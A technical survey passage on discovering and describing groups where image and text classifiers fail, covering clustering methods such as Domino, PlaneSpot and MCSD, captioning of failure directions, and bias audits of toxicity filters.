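In *No Subclass Left Behind*, Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020) clustered examples without using the classifier's errors, which they measured afterwards. Their method, GEORGE, takes the classifier's activations for all examples of one class and reduces their dimensionality with UMAP, which, like t-SNE, tries to keep neighbours together. It then clusters the result.

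Clustering a classifier's own activations can reveal failing groups because the classifier's output depends only on those activations. If two subclasses had the same distribution of activations, the classifier would do equally well on both. Subclasses with different accuracy must therefore be at least partly separable, and the larger the gap in accuracy, the more separable they are. This argument doesn't extend to an outside model's embeddings, and partly separable subclasses may not form distinct clusters.

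Sohoni and colleagues found that k-means and Gaussian mixtures often missed small clusters, even well-separated ones. These were often the rare subclasses on which the classifier did badly. GEORGE therefore chooses the number of clusters with a silhouette score, splits the data further to catch small clusters, and filters out splits that look spurious. If an example's average distance is $a$ to members of its own cluster and $b$ to members of the nearest other cluster, its silhouette is

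$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

An example with $a = 1$ and $b = 4$ scores 0.75. A score near 0 means the example lies between two clusters, and a negative score means it is closer to another cluster than to its own.

Sohoni and colleagues used accuracy on the worst cluster to estimate accuracy on the worst subclass in four image datasets. On average, this estimate was less than half as far from the true figure as overall accuracy was.

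### Searching for regions of high loss

Spotlight searches only for regions where the loss is high. Eyuboglu and colleagues describe it as placing a round Gaussian in the embedding space and adjusting it to maximise the expected loss of the examples it covers. Without a limit, the Gaussian could shrink onto the single worst example, so the user sets a minimum size, usually 2% of the held-out data. Loss doesn't distinguish a false alarm from a missed case, so one region can contain both. Domino tends to keep them apart because it models labels and predictions separately.

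Failing groups don't have to be round. MCSD, the method of Yu and colleagues, makes no assumption about shape, because it relies on links between neighbours. Let $q_{ij}$ be 1 if example $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of example $i$, and 0 otherwise. MCSD gives each example a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and maximises

$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij} \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \sum_i w_i \le \alpha n$$

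where $\ell_i$ is the loss on example $i$, $n$ is the number of examples and $\alpha$ is the largest share of them that the group may contain. The first sum rewards errors and the second rewards links inside the group.

Suppose the group can hold three examples. Three unrelated errors, each with a loss of 2, have a total score of 6. Three errors, each with a loss of 1.5, have a total score of $4.5 + 6\lambda$ if each is linked to the other two in both directions. The linked group scores higher when $\lambda$ is above 0.25.

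MCSD finds one group at a time. To find another, the auditor removes the first group from the data and runs the search again. Among blond people in CelebA, the first group consisted of men and the second of women in vintage-style photographs. The auditor chooses what share of the examples each group contains, so MCSD will add other examples to a failing group smaller than that share and leave out part of a larger one.

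Because MCSD needs only a loss for each example, it also works on object detectors. Yu and colleagues tested it on a street-scene detector, using average precision, which combines precision and recall. The detector scored 71.4% on pedestrians overall and 53.8% on the group that MCSD found. For traffic lights, it scored 69.2% overall and 57.3% on MCSD's group. All the sampled images in both groups were taken at night. Spotlight found a traffic-light group with a lower score, 46.3%, but that group was less coherent. The coherence measure favours MCSD, because it counts the same neighbour links that MCSD maximises.

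### Using graded outputs

A classifier's probabilities or raw scores contain more information than its final answer. PlaneSpot, the method from *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, uses them as follows:

1. Take the classifier's activations for all examples of one class.
2. Reduce them to a two-dimensional map with scvis and rescale both coordinates to run from 0 to 1.
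3. Add a third coordinate, the classifier's confidence in the true class multiplied by a weight $w$.
4. Fit a Gaussian mixture to the three coordinates.
5. Rank the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

Here the measure of error is one of only three coordinates, so it is more likely to affect the clusters than it would be in a long embedding. PlaneSpot gives it a weight of only 0.025, but distance under a Gaussian is scaled by the cluster's spread, so even a coordinate with a small range can separate groups.

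PlaneSpot chooses the number of clusters with the Bayesian information criterion, $p \ln n - 2 \ln L$, where $p$ is the number of fitted parameters, $n$ the number of examples and $L$ the likelihood. Lower is better, so an extra cluster helps only if it increases $2 \ln L$ by more than it increases $p \ln n$.

FACTS, the method that found the birds on water and at sunset, gets more informative outputs by training a second, deliberately biased classifier. Strong weight decay, a penalty on large weights, limits what this classifier can learn, so it relies on the easiest clue, such as grass for birds. Yenamandra and colleagues try several penalties and keep the one for which the probability given to the true class varies most within classes. A large variance suggests that the classifier is confident on birds on grass and wrong on other birds. On the training images, the biased classifier was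 23 percentage points more accurate on images that fit the spurious correlation than on images that break it. The gap for an ordinary classifier was 0.1 points.

FACTS then fits a separate mixture for each class. Each slice has one Gaussian over CLIP embeddings and another over the biased classifier's raw scores. An ablation on the dataset with five failing groups per class compared different inputs:

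| Input to the mixture | Precision-at-10 |
|---|---|
| Predicted label only | 0.26 |
| CLIP only | 0.38 |
| CLIP and predicted label | 0.38 |
| Raw scores only | 0.58 |
| CLIP and raw scores | 0.62 |

Adding the predicted label to CLIP made no difference, while adding the raw scores helped a great deal.

FACTS requires the training data and finds only spurious correlations. It also searches with the biased classifier instead of the audited classifier, so the groups it finds show where the training data could lead a classifier to fail. The auditor still has to measure whether the audited classifier fails on them.

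### Clustering only the errors

Yan, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *VISLIX*, clustered only an object detector's errors (false alarms and missed objects). They embedded each object together with a region around it twice the size of the detection window, because the surroundings can explain the error. In one example, a car detector had marked three barrels as a car, and the wider region showed that the barrels were in a motorcycle's sidecar.

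VISLIX reduces these embeddings to ten dimensions with UMAP and clusters them with HDBSCAN, which groups densely packed points. The auditor doesn't have to set the number of clusters in advance, and HDBSCAN leaves isolated errors out of the clusters as noise. For a car detector, one cluster contained airport scenes and another contained motorcycles.

A dense cluster of errors isn't necessarily an error slice, because the detector may have detected hundreds of similar objects correctly. VISLIX therefore adds a correct detection to a cluster if it lies closer to one of the cluster's errors than those errors typically lie to each other, then computes the cluster's precision and recall. This rule is probably too strict. If correct detections were scattered evenly among the errors, the rule would leave out roughly half of them and make the detector look worse on the group than it is.

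### Grouping new data without true labels

Domino needs an example's true label to assign it to a group, but after deployment the labels may arrive late or never. Bissoto and colleagues removed the label term from Domino's formula, leaving the embedding and the classifier's predicted probabilities. The modified method can then assign unlabeled images to its 15 groups.

A hospital could sort new patients this way before anyone has confirmed their diagnoses. It couldn't measure accuracy on those patients, but it could check whether more of them were falling into groups where the classifier had done badly on labelled data.

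Without the label, the model can only group similar images that received similar predictions; it can't directly separate correct predictions from incorrect ones. On a skin-cancer dataset, Bissoto and colleagues found a group of 721 harmless lesions and 17 cancers on which the classifier was 5% accurate. Cancer is rare in this dataset, so a group of images that the classifier marked "malignant" would consist mostly of false alarms even if the lesions had nothing else in common.

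### Choosing the settings

| Method | What it clusters | Number of groups | How errors enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | Outside embedding, cut to 128 numbers if it has more than 256 | 25, of which it returns the worst | Labels and predictions, with $\gamma = 10$ |
| GEORGE | UMAP version of the classifier's activations | Chosen by silhouette | Measured afterwards |
| Spotlight | Classifier's activations | One at a time | Loss |
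| PlaneSpot | Two-dimensional map plus confidence | Chosen by the Bayesian information criterion | Confidence, with $w = 0.025$ |
| FACTS | CLIP embedding and a biased classifier's scores | 36 per class | Raw scores |
| MCSD | Nearest-neighbour graph | One at a time | Loss |
| VISLIX | Ten-dimensional UMAP version of the errors | Set by density | Clusters errors only |

The settings can matter as much as the method. The PlaneSpot team tuned three methods on classifiers with planted failures in computer-generated shapes and measured the share of failures that each setting recovered:

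| Setting | Share of planted failures recovered |
|---|---|
| Domino, $\gamma$ = 5, 10, 15, 20 | 0.48, 0.72, 0.70, 0.60 |
| Spotlight, minimum size = 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% | 0.49, 0.88, 0.88, 0.48 |
| PlaneSpot, $w$ = 0, 0.025, 0.05, 0.1 | 0.57, 0.95, 0.88, 0.87 |

Spotlight did equally well on average with minimum sizes of 1% and 2%, but the two settings behaved very differently on broad and narrow failures. An auditor who doesn't know how large the failures are should run both.

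In a real audit, the auditor has no list of true failures for tuning the search settings, but they can plant a failure. They choose a group already identified by labels, such as side-view X-rays, and change some of its recorded predictions from right to wrong. They can then keep the settings that recover the group, restore the real predictions and run the search again. These settings may not work as well for real failures, so it helps to plant several failures of different sizes.

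**Number of clusters.** The auditor should fit more clusters than the failures they expect, because combining two clusters by eye is easier than noticing that one cluster contains two failures. The number of errors limits how many clusters are useful. With 1,000 images, 100 errors and 25 clusters, the average cluster has 40 images and four errors, which is too few to judge.

**The weight on errors.** An error weight $\gamma$ of 10 is a reasonable start for Domino with about 128 dimensions. Eyuboglu and colleagues advise lowering it if the groups look incoherent and raising it if the classifier does well on them. Bissoto and colleagues had recorded attributes, so they could measure each group's purity, meaning how far a single attribute value dominated it. As they raised $\gamma$, the performance gaps grew before purity fell. They stopped just before purity fell sharply, at 10 for chest X-rays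 and 50 for skin lesions.

**Dimensions.** A two-dimensional map has one advantage over 128 dimensions from PCA, which is that the auditor can look at it.

A sensible starting point for Spotlight's minimum group size is 1% or 2% of the data, but the auditor should also consider the number of images, since 2% of 500 images is only ten.

**Ranking.** Sorting groups by error rate favours tiny ones, and sorting by number of errors favours huge ones. PlaneSpot's product is a compromise:

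| Group | Errors | Error rate | Error rate × errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 images | 9 | 90% | 8.1 |
| 100 images | 50 | 50% | 25 |
| 1,000 images | 100 | 10% | 10 |

Ranking by the product puts the middle group first. The product doesn't measure harm, so an auditor may still want to start with a smaller group whose errors are dangerous.

### Signs of bad settings

If a group's images show two unrelated themes, the method has probably merged two failures. In tests on computer-generated shapes, merged groups contained 57% of the images from failures that PlaneSpot missed, compared with 36% for Domino and 33% for Spotlight. The embedding was usually not the cause. In eight of ten bad PlaneSpot merges that were examined, the failures were easy to tell apart on the two-dimensional map. To separate merged failures, the auditor can fit more clusters or cluster the suspicious group again by itself.

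A group can also be too broad, mixing images the classifier fails on with images it handles well. An earlier analysis of an ImageNet classifier concluded that it relied on hands to recognise the tench, a fish that anglers often hold up for the camera. PlaneSpot's map showed that the classifier did about as well on tench in nets as on tench in hands, and that the drop on images without hands came from tench underwater.

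Clustering can also split one failure across several groups. In some of Domino's tests, the planted failure was people wearing glasses, but Domino returned a group of men wearing glasses. An auditor could wrongly conclude that the classifier was biased against men. They can check this by comparing accuracy on women with glasses and on men without them. Some failures also form separate clusters because their images look so different. For example, photographs of ties without people included a distinct set of cats wearing ties.

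When $\gamma$ is too high, groups may just reproduce cells of the confusion matrix. For example, every image in a group might show a collapsed lung that the classifier missed, but the images might have nothing else in common. To check for this, the auditor can show a colleague the group and a random sample from the same cell. If the colleague can't tell which is which, the clustering has added nothing. The auditor can also lower $\gamma$, which will break up a group held together only by the predictions.

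It's worth looking through each cell of the confusion matrix before clustering. Eyuboglu and colleagues included a baseline that returned only these cells, and it beat Domino's mixture model on spurious correlations in photographs. If a classifier relies heavily on chest drains, for example, the cell of missed cases is already close to the error slice.

When $\gamma$ is too low, the groups look coherent but their accuracies are all close to the overall accuracy. Using too many clusters produces some groups with extreme accuracies, but the groups change each time the auditor refits the model from a different random start. Sohoni and colleagues found that using too many clusters made their estimates of worst-group accuracy unstable and too pessimistic. The auditor should refit several times and keep the groups that reappear with mostly the same members.

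Some failures are hard to capture with any setting. A rare failure may appear as a few scattered outliers, which a Gaussian mixture tends to absorb into larger clusters and HDBSCAN may discard as noise. Other failures have no clear boundary. On the PlaneSpot team's map of baseball glove images, the classifier's confidence fell gradually towards a region showing people with gloves away from a baseball field. Confidence was already dropping in the surrounding images, almost all of which were taken on baseball fields, so any boundary a clustering method drew would be partly arbitrary.

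## Describing a discovered group in words

A clustering method might return 40 bird photographs on which the classifier is 21% accurate. An auditor can do little with these photographs until someone describes what they have in common. If the description is "birds on water", anyone can test it by collecting other photographs of birds on water and checking whether the classifier fails on those too.

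A person can look at the images and write the description. But Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that the shared attribute can be hard to spot even when a group is coherent, and two people may describe the same images differently.

The choice of words also affects what a developer does next. When Jain and colleagues fitted an error probe on chest X-rays without effusion (fluid around the lungs), the images it ranked worst were blurrier and darker than the rest. According to the records, many were also AP images, which may be a better description. In an AP image the X-ray beam passes from front to back, and hospitals often use this view when a patient is too ill to stand. AP images made up 38% of the class, 55% of the classifier's errors and 60% of the images the probe flagged. The description "blurry images" might lead a developer to try sharpening them, while "AP images" would lead the developer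 to check whether the classifier was using the patient's position as a sign of illness.

Most automatic methods compare the failing images with other images of the same class and look for words that fit the difference.

### Finding the nearest phrase

Domino chooses a description from a list of candidate phrases. It averages the embeddings in a slice, weighting each image by its share of membership, to get $\bar z_S$. It then subtracts $\bar z_c$, the average embedding of the slice's most common class, and scores each phrase embedding $t$ by

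$$t \cdot (\bar z_S - \bar z_c)$$

The phrase with the highest score becomes the description. Without the subtraction, the best phrase for a group of birds on water would probably be "bird". The subtraction also cancels the roughly constant offset between CLIP's image and text regions, because both averages come from images.

Someone has to supply the phrases. Eyuboglu and colleagues used a different source for each kind of data:

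| Data | Candidate phrases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs | "A photo of" followed by one common word from English Wikipedia | 10,000 |
| Celebrity faces | About 30 templates, such as "a photo of a … woman", with the gaps filled by a language model | 10,000 |
| Chest X-rays | Doctors' reports | 159,830 |
| EEG recordings | Doctors' reports | 41,258 |

When the candidate descriptions are medical reports, a group's description is a passage that a doctor wrote about one patient. For three seizure classifiers that failed on young patients, Domino returned reports that mentioned the patient's young age. The team could publish only fragments of these reports because of patient privacy, and a hospital sharing its audit would face the same restriction.

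### Captioning a failure direction

Jain and colleagues skip the group and caption the error probe's direction itself. They start with a generic reference caption, such as "a photo of a person", and a set of more specific ones. If $r$ is the embedding of the reference caption and $c$ that of a specific one, the difference between them is

$$d = \frac{c - r}{\lVert c - r \rVert}$$

This represents what the specific caption adds. Dividing by the length keeps only the direction of the change. The probe then scores $d$ as if it were an image.

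Take the two-dimensional probe from earlier, with $w = (-2, 1)$ and $b = 0.2$, fitted on photographs of old people. Suppose "a photo of a woman" differs from the reference caption by (1, 0), and "a photo of a person with glasses" differs from it by (0, 1). Their scores are

$$-2 \times 1 + 1 \times 0 + 0.2 = -1.8 \qquad \text{and} \qquad -2 \times 0 + 1 \times 1 + 0.2 = 1.2$$

The probe gives errors negative scores, so the caption with the lowest score describes the failure. Here that caption is "a photo of a woman". The paper's main text states this rule correctly, but its appendix uses an argmax, which picks the highest score. Code that follows the appendix would return "a photo of a person with glasses", which describes the people the classifier handles best.

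A longer caption can outrank a shorter one by adding a detail that happens to fit. For example, if "a photo of a woman without glasses" differs from the reference by (0.71, −0.71), it scores −1.92, slightly lower than "a photo of a woman", although sex matters far more than glasses.

For their real age classifier, Jain and colleagues combined adjectives, nouns and facial features into 297 captions. The three that best matched errors on old people all described a "young woman", with an oval face, heavy makeup or brown hair. The classifier did badly on old women, so "woman" was right, but "young" can't be literally true of a class of old people, and the classifier was 91.5% accurate on young women. The old people it got wrong probably tended to look young. The captions make sense as comparisons, describing faces that look younger and more feminine than the average face in the class.

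The same effect may explain a result in *CB-SLICE*, where Domino's description of one group of women misclassified as men included the word "man".

An image generator can also turn a failure direction into pictures. Jain and colleagues moved the embedding of "a photo of a cat" partway towards the failure direction and passed it to a generator that accepts CLIP embeddings. The generator produced white cats on grass, which matched the best caption. Across the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the classifier did worse on such images than on ones generated from the plain reference caption. This approach needs no list of captions, but a person still has to describe the images.

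### Taking keywords from generated captions

Kim, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation*, object that a fixed list of phrases limits an audit to failures someone has already thought of. Their method, Bias-to-Text, gets its words from the images:

1. Collect the images of one class that the classifier got wrong.
2. Generate a caption for each with a captioning model.
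3. Extract common keywords from the captions.
4. Score each keyword by its average cosine similarity to the misclassified images minus its average similarity to the correctly classified ones.

The last step removes words that fit the whole class. Captions of misclassified waterbirds often contain "bird", but so would captions of the others.

| Class | Keyword | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blond people | man | 1.06 |
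| Blond people | face | −0.28 |
| Blond people | actress | −1.63 |
| Waterbirds | bamboo forest | 3.61 |
| Waterbirds | bamboo | 2.85 |
| Waterbirds | forest | 2.27 |
| Waterbirds | bird | −0.09 |

The scores must have been multiplied, probably by 100, because two cosine similarities can't differ by more than 2. "Man" and "forest" match the known failures on blond men and on waterbirds photographed on land. "Bamboo" is more specific than the dataset's label, "land".

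Kim and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between a keyword's score and the classifier's performance on images that resemble the keyword. This is weaker evidence than it looks because they calculated both numbers from the same CLIP similarities and the same split into right and wrong predictions, which almost guarantees a strong correlation. A more useful result is that five captioning models all produced "man", "forest" and "beach" but differed on finer details such as "rainforest" and "lake", so an auditor could combine several models to get more candidate keywords.

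Keywords still need interpretation. For photographs with artificial frost, Bias-to-Text returned "window", because the frost made them look like views through an icy pane. For wardrobes in low-income homes, it returned "cave", because many stood in dark rooms. In ImageNet, it returned "bee" for images labelled "fly" that were counted as misclassified. Some of those images showed bees, so the classifier was right and the labels were wrong.

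The method also depends on which details the captioning model tends to include. Kim and colleagues warn that models trained on web images may produce uninformative captions for medical and satellite images.

### Comparing words in medical reports

Liu and colleagues use radiologists' reports to describe the groups they find in chest X-rays. They compare the reports and metadata for a failing group with those for correctly classified images of the same class.

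They measure each word by TF-IDF, which is high when a word is frequent in one report but rare across reports in general. A word's distinctiveness is its average TF-IDF in the failing group minus its average in the comparison group. If "tube" averages 0.12 in the failing group and 0.03 in the comparison group, it scores 0.09. "Chest" would score close to zero because it is common in both. They then check the top words against the images with BiomedCLIP, using the same subtraction as Bias-to-Text.

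They tested this on their three planted failures. For the failure involving support devices, the distinctive words included "tube" and "line". For the one involving side-view images, the top word was "lateral".

For the third failure, on frontal images with corrupted labels, the word was "portable". This is only an indirect clue, because portable machines usually take AP images, which are frontal. A radiologist would probably make the connection, but a software engineer might not. Comparing all the errors without clustering gave only "normal". Liu and colleagues don't report how often the top word was right, so these results show that the method can work but not how reliable it is.

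Word counts also ignore negation. "No chest tube" and "chest tube in place" both count towards "tube", so the auditor should read some of the reports before deciding whether the classifier is failing on patients with a chest tube or those without one.

### Asking a model to look at the images

The newest approach is to give the images to a vision-language model, which describes them in free text. Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, did this in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026). They subtracted each class's average embedding from the embeddings of its images and clustered the results. For each cluster, they made a collage of ten images and asked GPT-5 mini for five common features, ranked by importance.

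The team tested the method on a dog-breed classifier that was 90% accurate on 887 test images. The nine clusters included puppies, dogs in snow and dogs lying on furniture. The team checked the leading features by hand and found that they were true of 79% to 100% of the images in each cluster they assessed.

However, a feature can be true of a group without distinguishing it. "Centered" appeared in the descriptions of five of the nine clusters, because the dog is in the middle of most dog photographs. GPT-5 mini received only the cluster it was describing, with no other dogs for comparison, so it couldn't subtract what was typical of the class, as the earlier methods do.

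The weakest cluster had an accuracy of 71%. Its description listed cluttered backgrounds, blur and "varied lighting", the last of which describes a difference among the images more than a feature they share. The cluster contained only 14 images, so its low accuracy reflects about four errors.

In VISLIX, Yan and colleagues prompt LLaVA, a vision-language model, with fixed questions about each error, such as what the weather is like and what is blocking the object. GPT-3.5 generates up to ten follow-up questions for LLaVA and writes an explanation of that error. GPT-3.5 then summarises the most typical explanations into one for the group.

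Six engineers who work on driver-assistance systems tried the tool and liked it overall, though two found the explanations superficial. The engineers agreed with its explanation that a car detector made errors at airports because trucks and aeroplanes looked like cars. One engineer also noticed that some of the "false alarms" were real cars that nobody had labelled, which the explanation did not mention.

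### How often the description is right

Of the methods above, only Domino and that of Jain and colleagues have published rates for naming a planted failure correctly:

| Test | Candidates | True name ranked first | True name near the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino, rare subgroups | 10,000 | 34.7% | 57.4% (top ten) |
| Domino, spurious correlations | 10,000 | 41.0% | 55.4% (top ten) |
| Domino, mislabelled subgroups | 10,000 | 39.0% | 48.7% (top ten) |
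| Jain and colleagues, CIFAR-100 | 5 | 80% | 95% (top two) |

Domino's figures are for photographs and count synonyms as correct. Some of its misses probably come from the clustering, since no phrase can correctly name a group that mixes two failures.

The 80% came from a far easier task than Domino's. For aquatic mammals, the only candidates were the five subclasses, one of which had to be right. Random guessing would put the true name first 20% of the time and in the top two 40% of the time. With Domino's 10,000 candidates, a random guess would almost never be right. Domino's test is therefore closer to a real audit, where nobody knows the answer in advance. Based on its results, an auditor should expect the first phrase to be wrong more often than right, and should read at least the top ten.

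### How descriptions go wrong

**A description can be too specific.** Jain and colleagues ran Domino on their age classifier with two groups. The top phrases for one were "a photo of her debut album", "a photo of carole lombard" (a 1930s film star) and "a photo of tina turner". Domino returned Lombard's name because it lay close to the group's average, which doesn't show that the classifier fails on photos of her. All three phrases point to women, which was the right answer for old people, so it helps to look for what the top phrases share.

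**The right phrase is missing from the list.** A method that picks the best candidate returns one even when none fits. If the captions for the two-dimensional probe mentioned glasses but not sex, "A photo of a person without glasses", at (0, −1), would score −0.8 and come first, and the auditor would report a minor pattern as the main one. Domino's list for everyday photographs has a similar gap because each phrase adds only one word, so it could return "water" for birds on water but not "a small bird partly hidden by reeds".

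Adding more phrases helps only up to a point. Jain and colleagues advise keeping candidate phrases relevant to the class, because the probe was not trained on anything like an irrelevant caption and may score it unpredictably. Zhang and colleagues' GH-ESD avoids this problem by starting from descriptions, but it can still miss a failure that no description covers.

**A fluent, confident description is no evidence that a group has anything in common.** In the dog experiment, the clustering method left 469 of the 887 images unclustered. Alblas and colleagues had GPT-5 mini describe these images too, and it returned "side-facing, outdoor, low-angle, occluded, cluttered-background", which reads just like the descriptions of the real clusters.

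**A description can omit an obvious feature.** Alblas and colleagues also tested a classifier of military vehicles on frames from three videos. One cluster came almost entirely from a video with poor picture quality, and the classifier was only 44% accurate on it. The cluster's description was "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", which doesn't mention picture quality and could apply to almost any set of photographs.

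**The stated cause can be wrong.** VISLIX attributed one group of a dog detector's errors to the detector mistaking towels and pillows for parts of a dog. Yan and colleagues looked at the images and thought it more likely that the detector had found only part of each dog, often because a towel or pillow was in the way. Most of the explanations for single images were sound, so the mistake probably arose when GPT-3.5 combined them.

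**The words reflect the describing model's biases.** Bias-to-Text returned "native" for the women whom Domino described as "man". *CB-SLICE* warns that such a label could mislead people trying to fix the classifier and could worsen existing inequalities.

An auditor can catch many of these mistakes with a blind check. They mix images from the failing group with correctly classified images of the same class, and ask someone who doesn't know which is which to mark those that fit the description. If "indoors" fits 90% of the failing group and 30% of the others, it describes a real difference. If it also fits 85% of the others, the auditor should discard it. Showing that the classifier uses the feature takes a separate experiment.

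## Auditing text classifiers

Text classifiers can be audited with the same steps as image classifiers, but text embeddings mostly capture topic, and many errors depend on other features of the text. A toxicity filter, which marks comments as toxic or acceptable, is a good example. It can remove harmless comments or leave abusive ones up, and both kinds of error tend to affect some groups of people more than others.

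### Known biases in toxicity filters

Words such as "gay" or "Muslim" appear often in abusive comments, so a classifier trained on those comments can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of abuse. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) traces this finding to research from 2018 and describes a 2021 test of four systems on HateCheck, a public set of short hateful and harmless sentences. The systems correctly classified only about 18% to 40% of harmless sentences with reclaimed slurs, such as "We fought hard for queer rights", but almost all sentences with harmless swearing.

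Text classifiers can also be biased against dialects. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (2019) found substantial bias against tweets in language associated with Black Americans in every dataset it tested. Vocabulary doesn't fully explain this, because among tweets containing the same sexist insult, one classifier was 2.7 times more likely to label those in Black-associated language as hate speech. *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) cites a false positive rate as high as 46% on African American English.

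Part of the problem is the labels. According to Sabadin and colleagues, annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its likely dialect. If annotators and the filter both mistake a harmless tweet for abuse, the audit counts the prediction as correct, so a search through the errors will not find it. An auditor who suspects dialect bias should therefore get new labels from people who speak the dialect.

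*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial filters in 2024 and found that they still had similar problems. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 comments about Jewish people, although half of the 400 were harmless. On the full dataset that these comments came from, Jigsaw's Perspective API made the opposite mistake, flagging 1.2% of harmless comments but missing 75.4% of toxic ones. Its AUC was 0.83, so a lower threshold would have caught many of the comments it missed. An auditor should try other thresholds before looking for a subtler cause.

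Newer systems built on language models also flag text about some groups more often than others. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) tested three guardrail models, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of web sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For Qwen3Guard, the figures were 68.3% and 43.6%. All of these sentences had already set off at least one of four simpler filters, which helps to explain the high rates. The two sets of sentences may also differ in content, so the difference in flag rates may not reflect a difference in error rates. But two annotators read a sample of 500 sentences and would have kept 91.3% of the ones the guardrails flagged.

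The bias extends to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) found that these models matched human preferences 4% less often on African American Language than on mainstream English.

### Why topic hides other patterns

To embed a text, a model splits it into tokens (words or parts of words), computes a list of numbers for each, and usually averages the lists. A comment that insults immigrants and one that quotes the insult to condemn it share many words, so their embeddings lie close together. The toxicity of a comment may depend on a "not", a pair of quotation marks or the identity of the speaker, none of which changes the average much.

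Suppose 10% of the comments on every topic contain a negated insult, such as "she is not an idiot". The filter is wrong on 40% of these and 5% of the others. If the clusters follow topic, each has an error rate of

$$0.10 \times 0.40 + 0.90 \times 0.05 = 8.5\%$$

This is also the overall error rate, so no cluster stands out, even though negated insults account for nearly half of the errors.

An error probe is more likely to work, because it only needs negation to move embeddings in roughly the same direction whatever the topic. *Not Safe for All* (2026) provides some indirect evidence that dialect does this. It rewrote prompts for image generators in several English dialects and compared them with prompts containing typos. The typos moved the embeddings by a similar distance but barely affected the safety filters, while dialect often affected them substantially. The dialect shifts were also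 less similar to the typo shifts than two sets of typo shifts were to each other. So dialect doesn't just add noise to the embeddings, but a probe would also need the shift to be consistent from one sentence to the next.

Groups with a shared vocabulary are easier to recognise. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers to recognise groups of comments from a language model's activations, choosing which comments to label next. A few hundred labels were enough for comments about women or Christians. For comments that readers had marked "disagree" or "sad", accuracy hardly improved with fewer than 1,000 labels.

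Adding the classifier's predictions to the embedding, as Domino does for images, can help. *AIA²* (2026) does this for text and argues that embeddings alone don't capture how the classifier behaves, while grouping by predictions alone puts unrelated texts together. In the negation example, adding predictions would separate flagged comments from unflagged ones, but the groups might still reflect topic.

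### Embedding-based discovery on text

Yu and colleagues applied MCSD, their neighbour-based search, to a toxicity classifier trained on CivilComments, a collection of 244,436 online comments. The embeddings came from a frozen copy of BERT, an older language model. The table gives the classifier's accuracy on the group that each method found:

| Method | Toxic comments | Non-toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
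| Spotlight | 48.6% | 91.0% |
| Domino | 56.1% | 87.9% |
| PlaneSpot | 46.3% | 96.5% |
| MCSD | 25.2% | 60.8% |
| All comments in the class | 61.2% | 90.9% |

The classifier did much worse on the groups MCSD found than on those the other methods found. On non-toxic comments, Spotlight and PlaneSpot returned groups on which the classifier did slightly better than average.

To describe the toxic group, Yu and colleagues gave ChatGPT ten of the group's comments and ten from the toxic class as a whole. ChatGPT described the first ten as detailed discussions that criticised conservatism and defended marginalised groups. The researchers read the comments and agreed that most were positive about minorities, which suggests that the classifier treated a positive attitude as a sign that a comment was harmless. The description doesn't fit all ten comments, since one mocks the intelligence of a leader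 of "libs". The description also covers only abuse that the classifier missed, so an auditor worried about censorship would need to describe the non-toxic group.

SEAL, an interactive tool from Rajani, Liang and colleagues (2022), in *SEAL*, starts from the errors instead. It works as follows:

1. Keep the roughly 2% of texts with the highest loss.
2. Cluster them with k-means, using the classifier's own last-layer activations.
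3. Split any cluster with more than 25 texts.
4. Ask GPT-3 for a short label for each cluster.

The third step is there because GPT-3 gave larger clusters generic labels such as "customer reviews of products". The team tried SEAL on classifiers that label reviews as positive or negative, then measured accuracy on all the reviews that matched each label:

| Group | Reviews | Accuracy on group | Overall accuracy |
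|---|---|---|---|
| Movie theatres (Yelp) | 231 | 85% | 95% |
| Waterfront businesses (Yelp) | 11 | 72% | 95% |
| Bath products (Amazon) | 78 | 79% | 89% |
| The book *Eragon* (Amazon) | 28 | 67% | 89% |
| Mystery films (IMDB) | 72 | 75% | 86% |

Almost every group corresponds to a topic. The largest groups are fairly convincing, but the result for waterfront businesses is based on three errors. A topic also doesn't explain why the classifier fails, since nothing about bath products should make a review hard to classify.

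In the SEAL demonstration, a person found the most useful pattern by reading the highest-loss reviews. Some customers had expected a bad experience but had a good one, and their reviews were positive overall despite containing a lot of negative language. The clusters then helped the person find more of these reviews. SEAL also exposed wrong labels. Some reviews in a group named "trashy movies" were labeled positive, but the classifier had correctly called them negative.

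### Splitting an embedding into features

Topic dominates text embeddings, but a sparse autoencoder can separate out other properties by rewriting each embedding as a few active features from a long list. Many of these features have a meaning that a person can name. If negation has its own feature, a regression can link it to errors across all topics at once.

Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, built a method called HypotheSAEs on this idea. For a text embedding $e$, the autoencoder computes

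$$z = \text{ReLU}\big(\text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(e-b_{\text{pre}})+b_{\text{enc}})\big), \qquad \hat e = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to minimise $\lVert e - \hat e \rVert^2$, so the few features left in $z$ have to capture as much of the embedding as possible. The embeddings in the experiments had 1,536 numbers, and the autoencoders had roughly a thousand features.

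A comment defending refugees might become 0.8 of an "immigration" feature plus 0.3 of a "negation" feature. Its embedding would still resemble those of other comments about immigration, but negation would have its own number. *Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) lists a feature like this from speeches in the US Congress, which responds to "phrases emphasizing negation or absence". *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the technique to compare the answers of different chatbots and found differences in form as well as topic, including malformed characters and the use of backticks.

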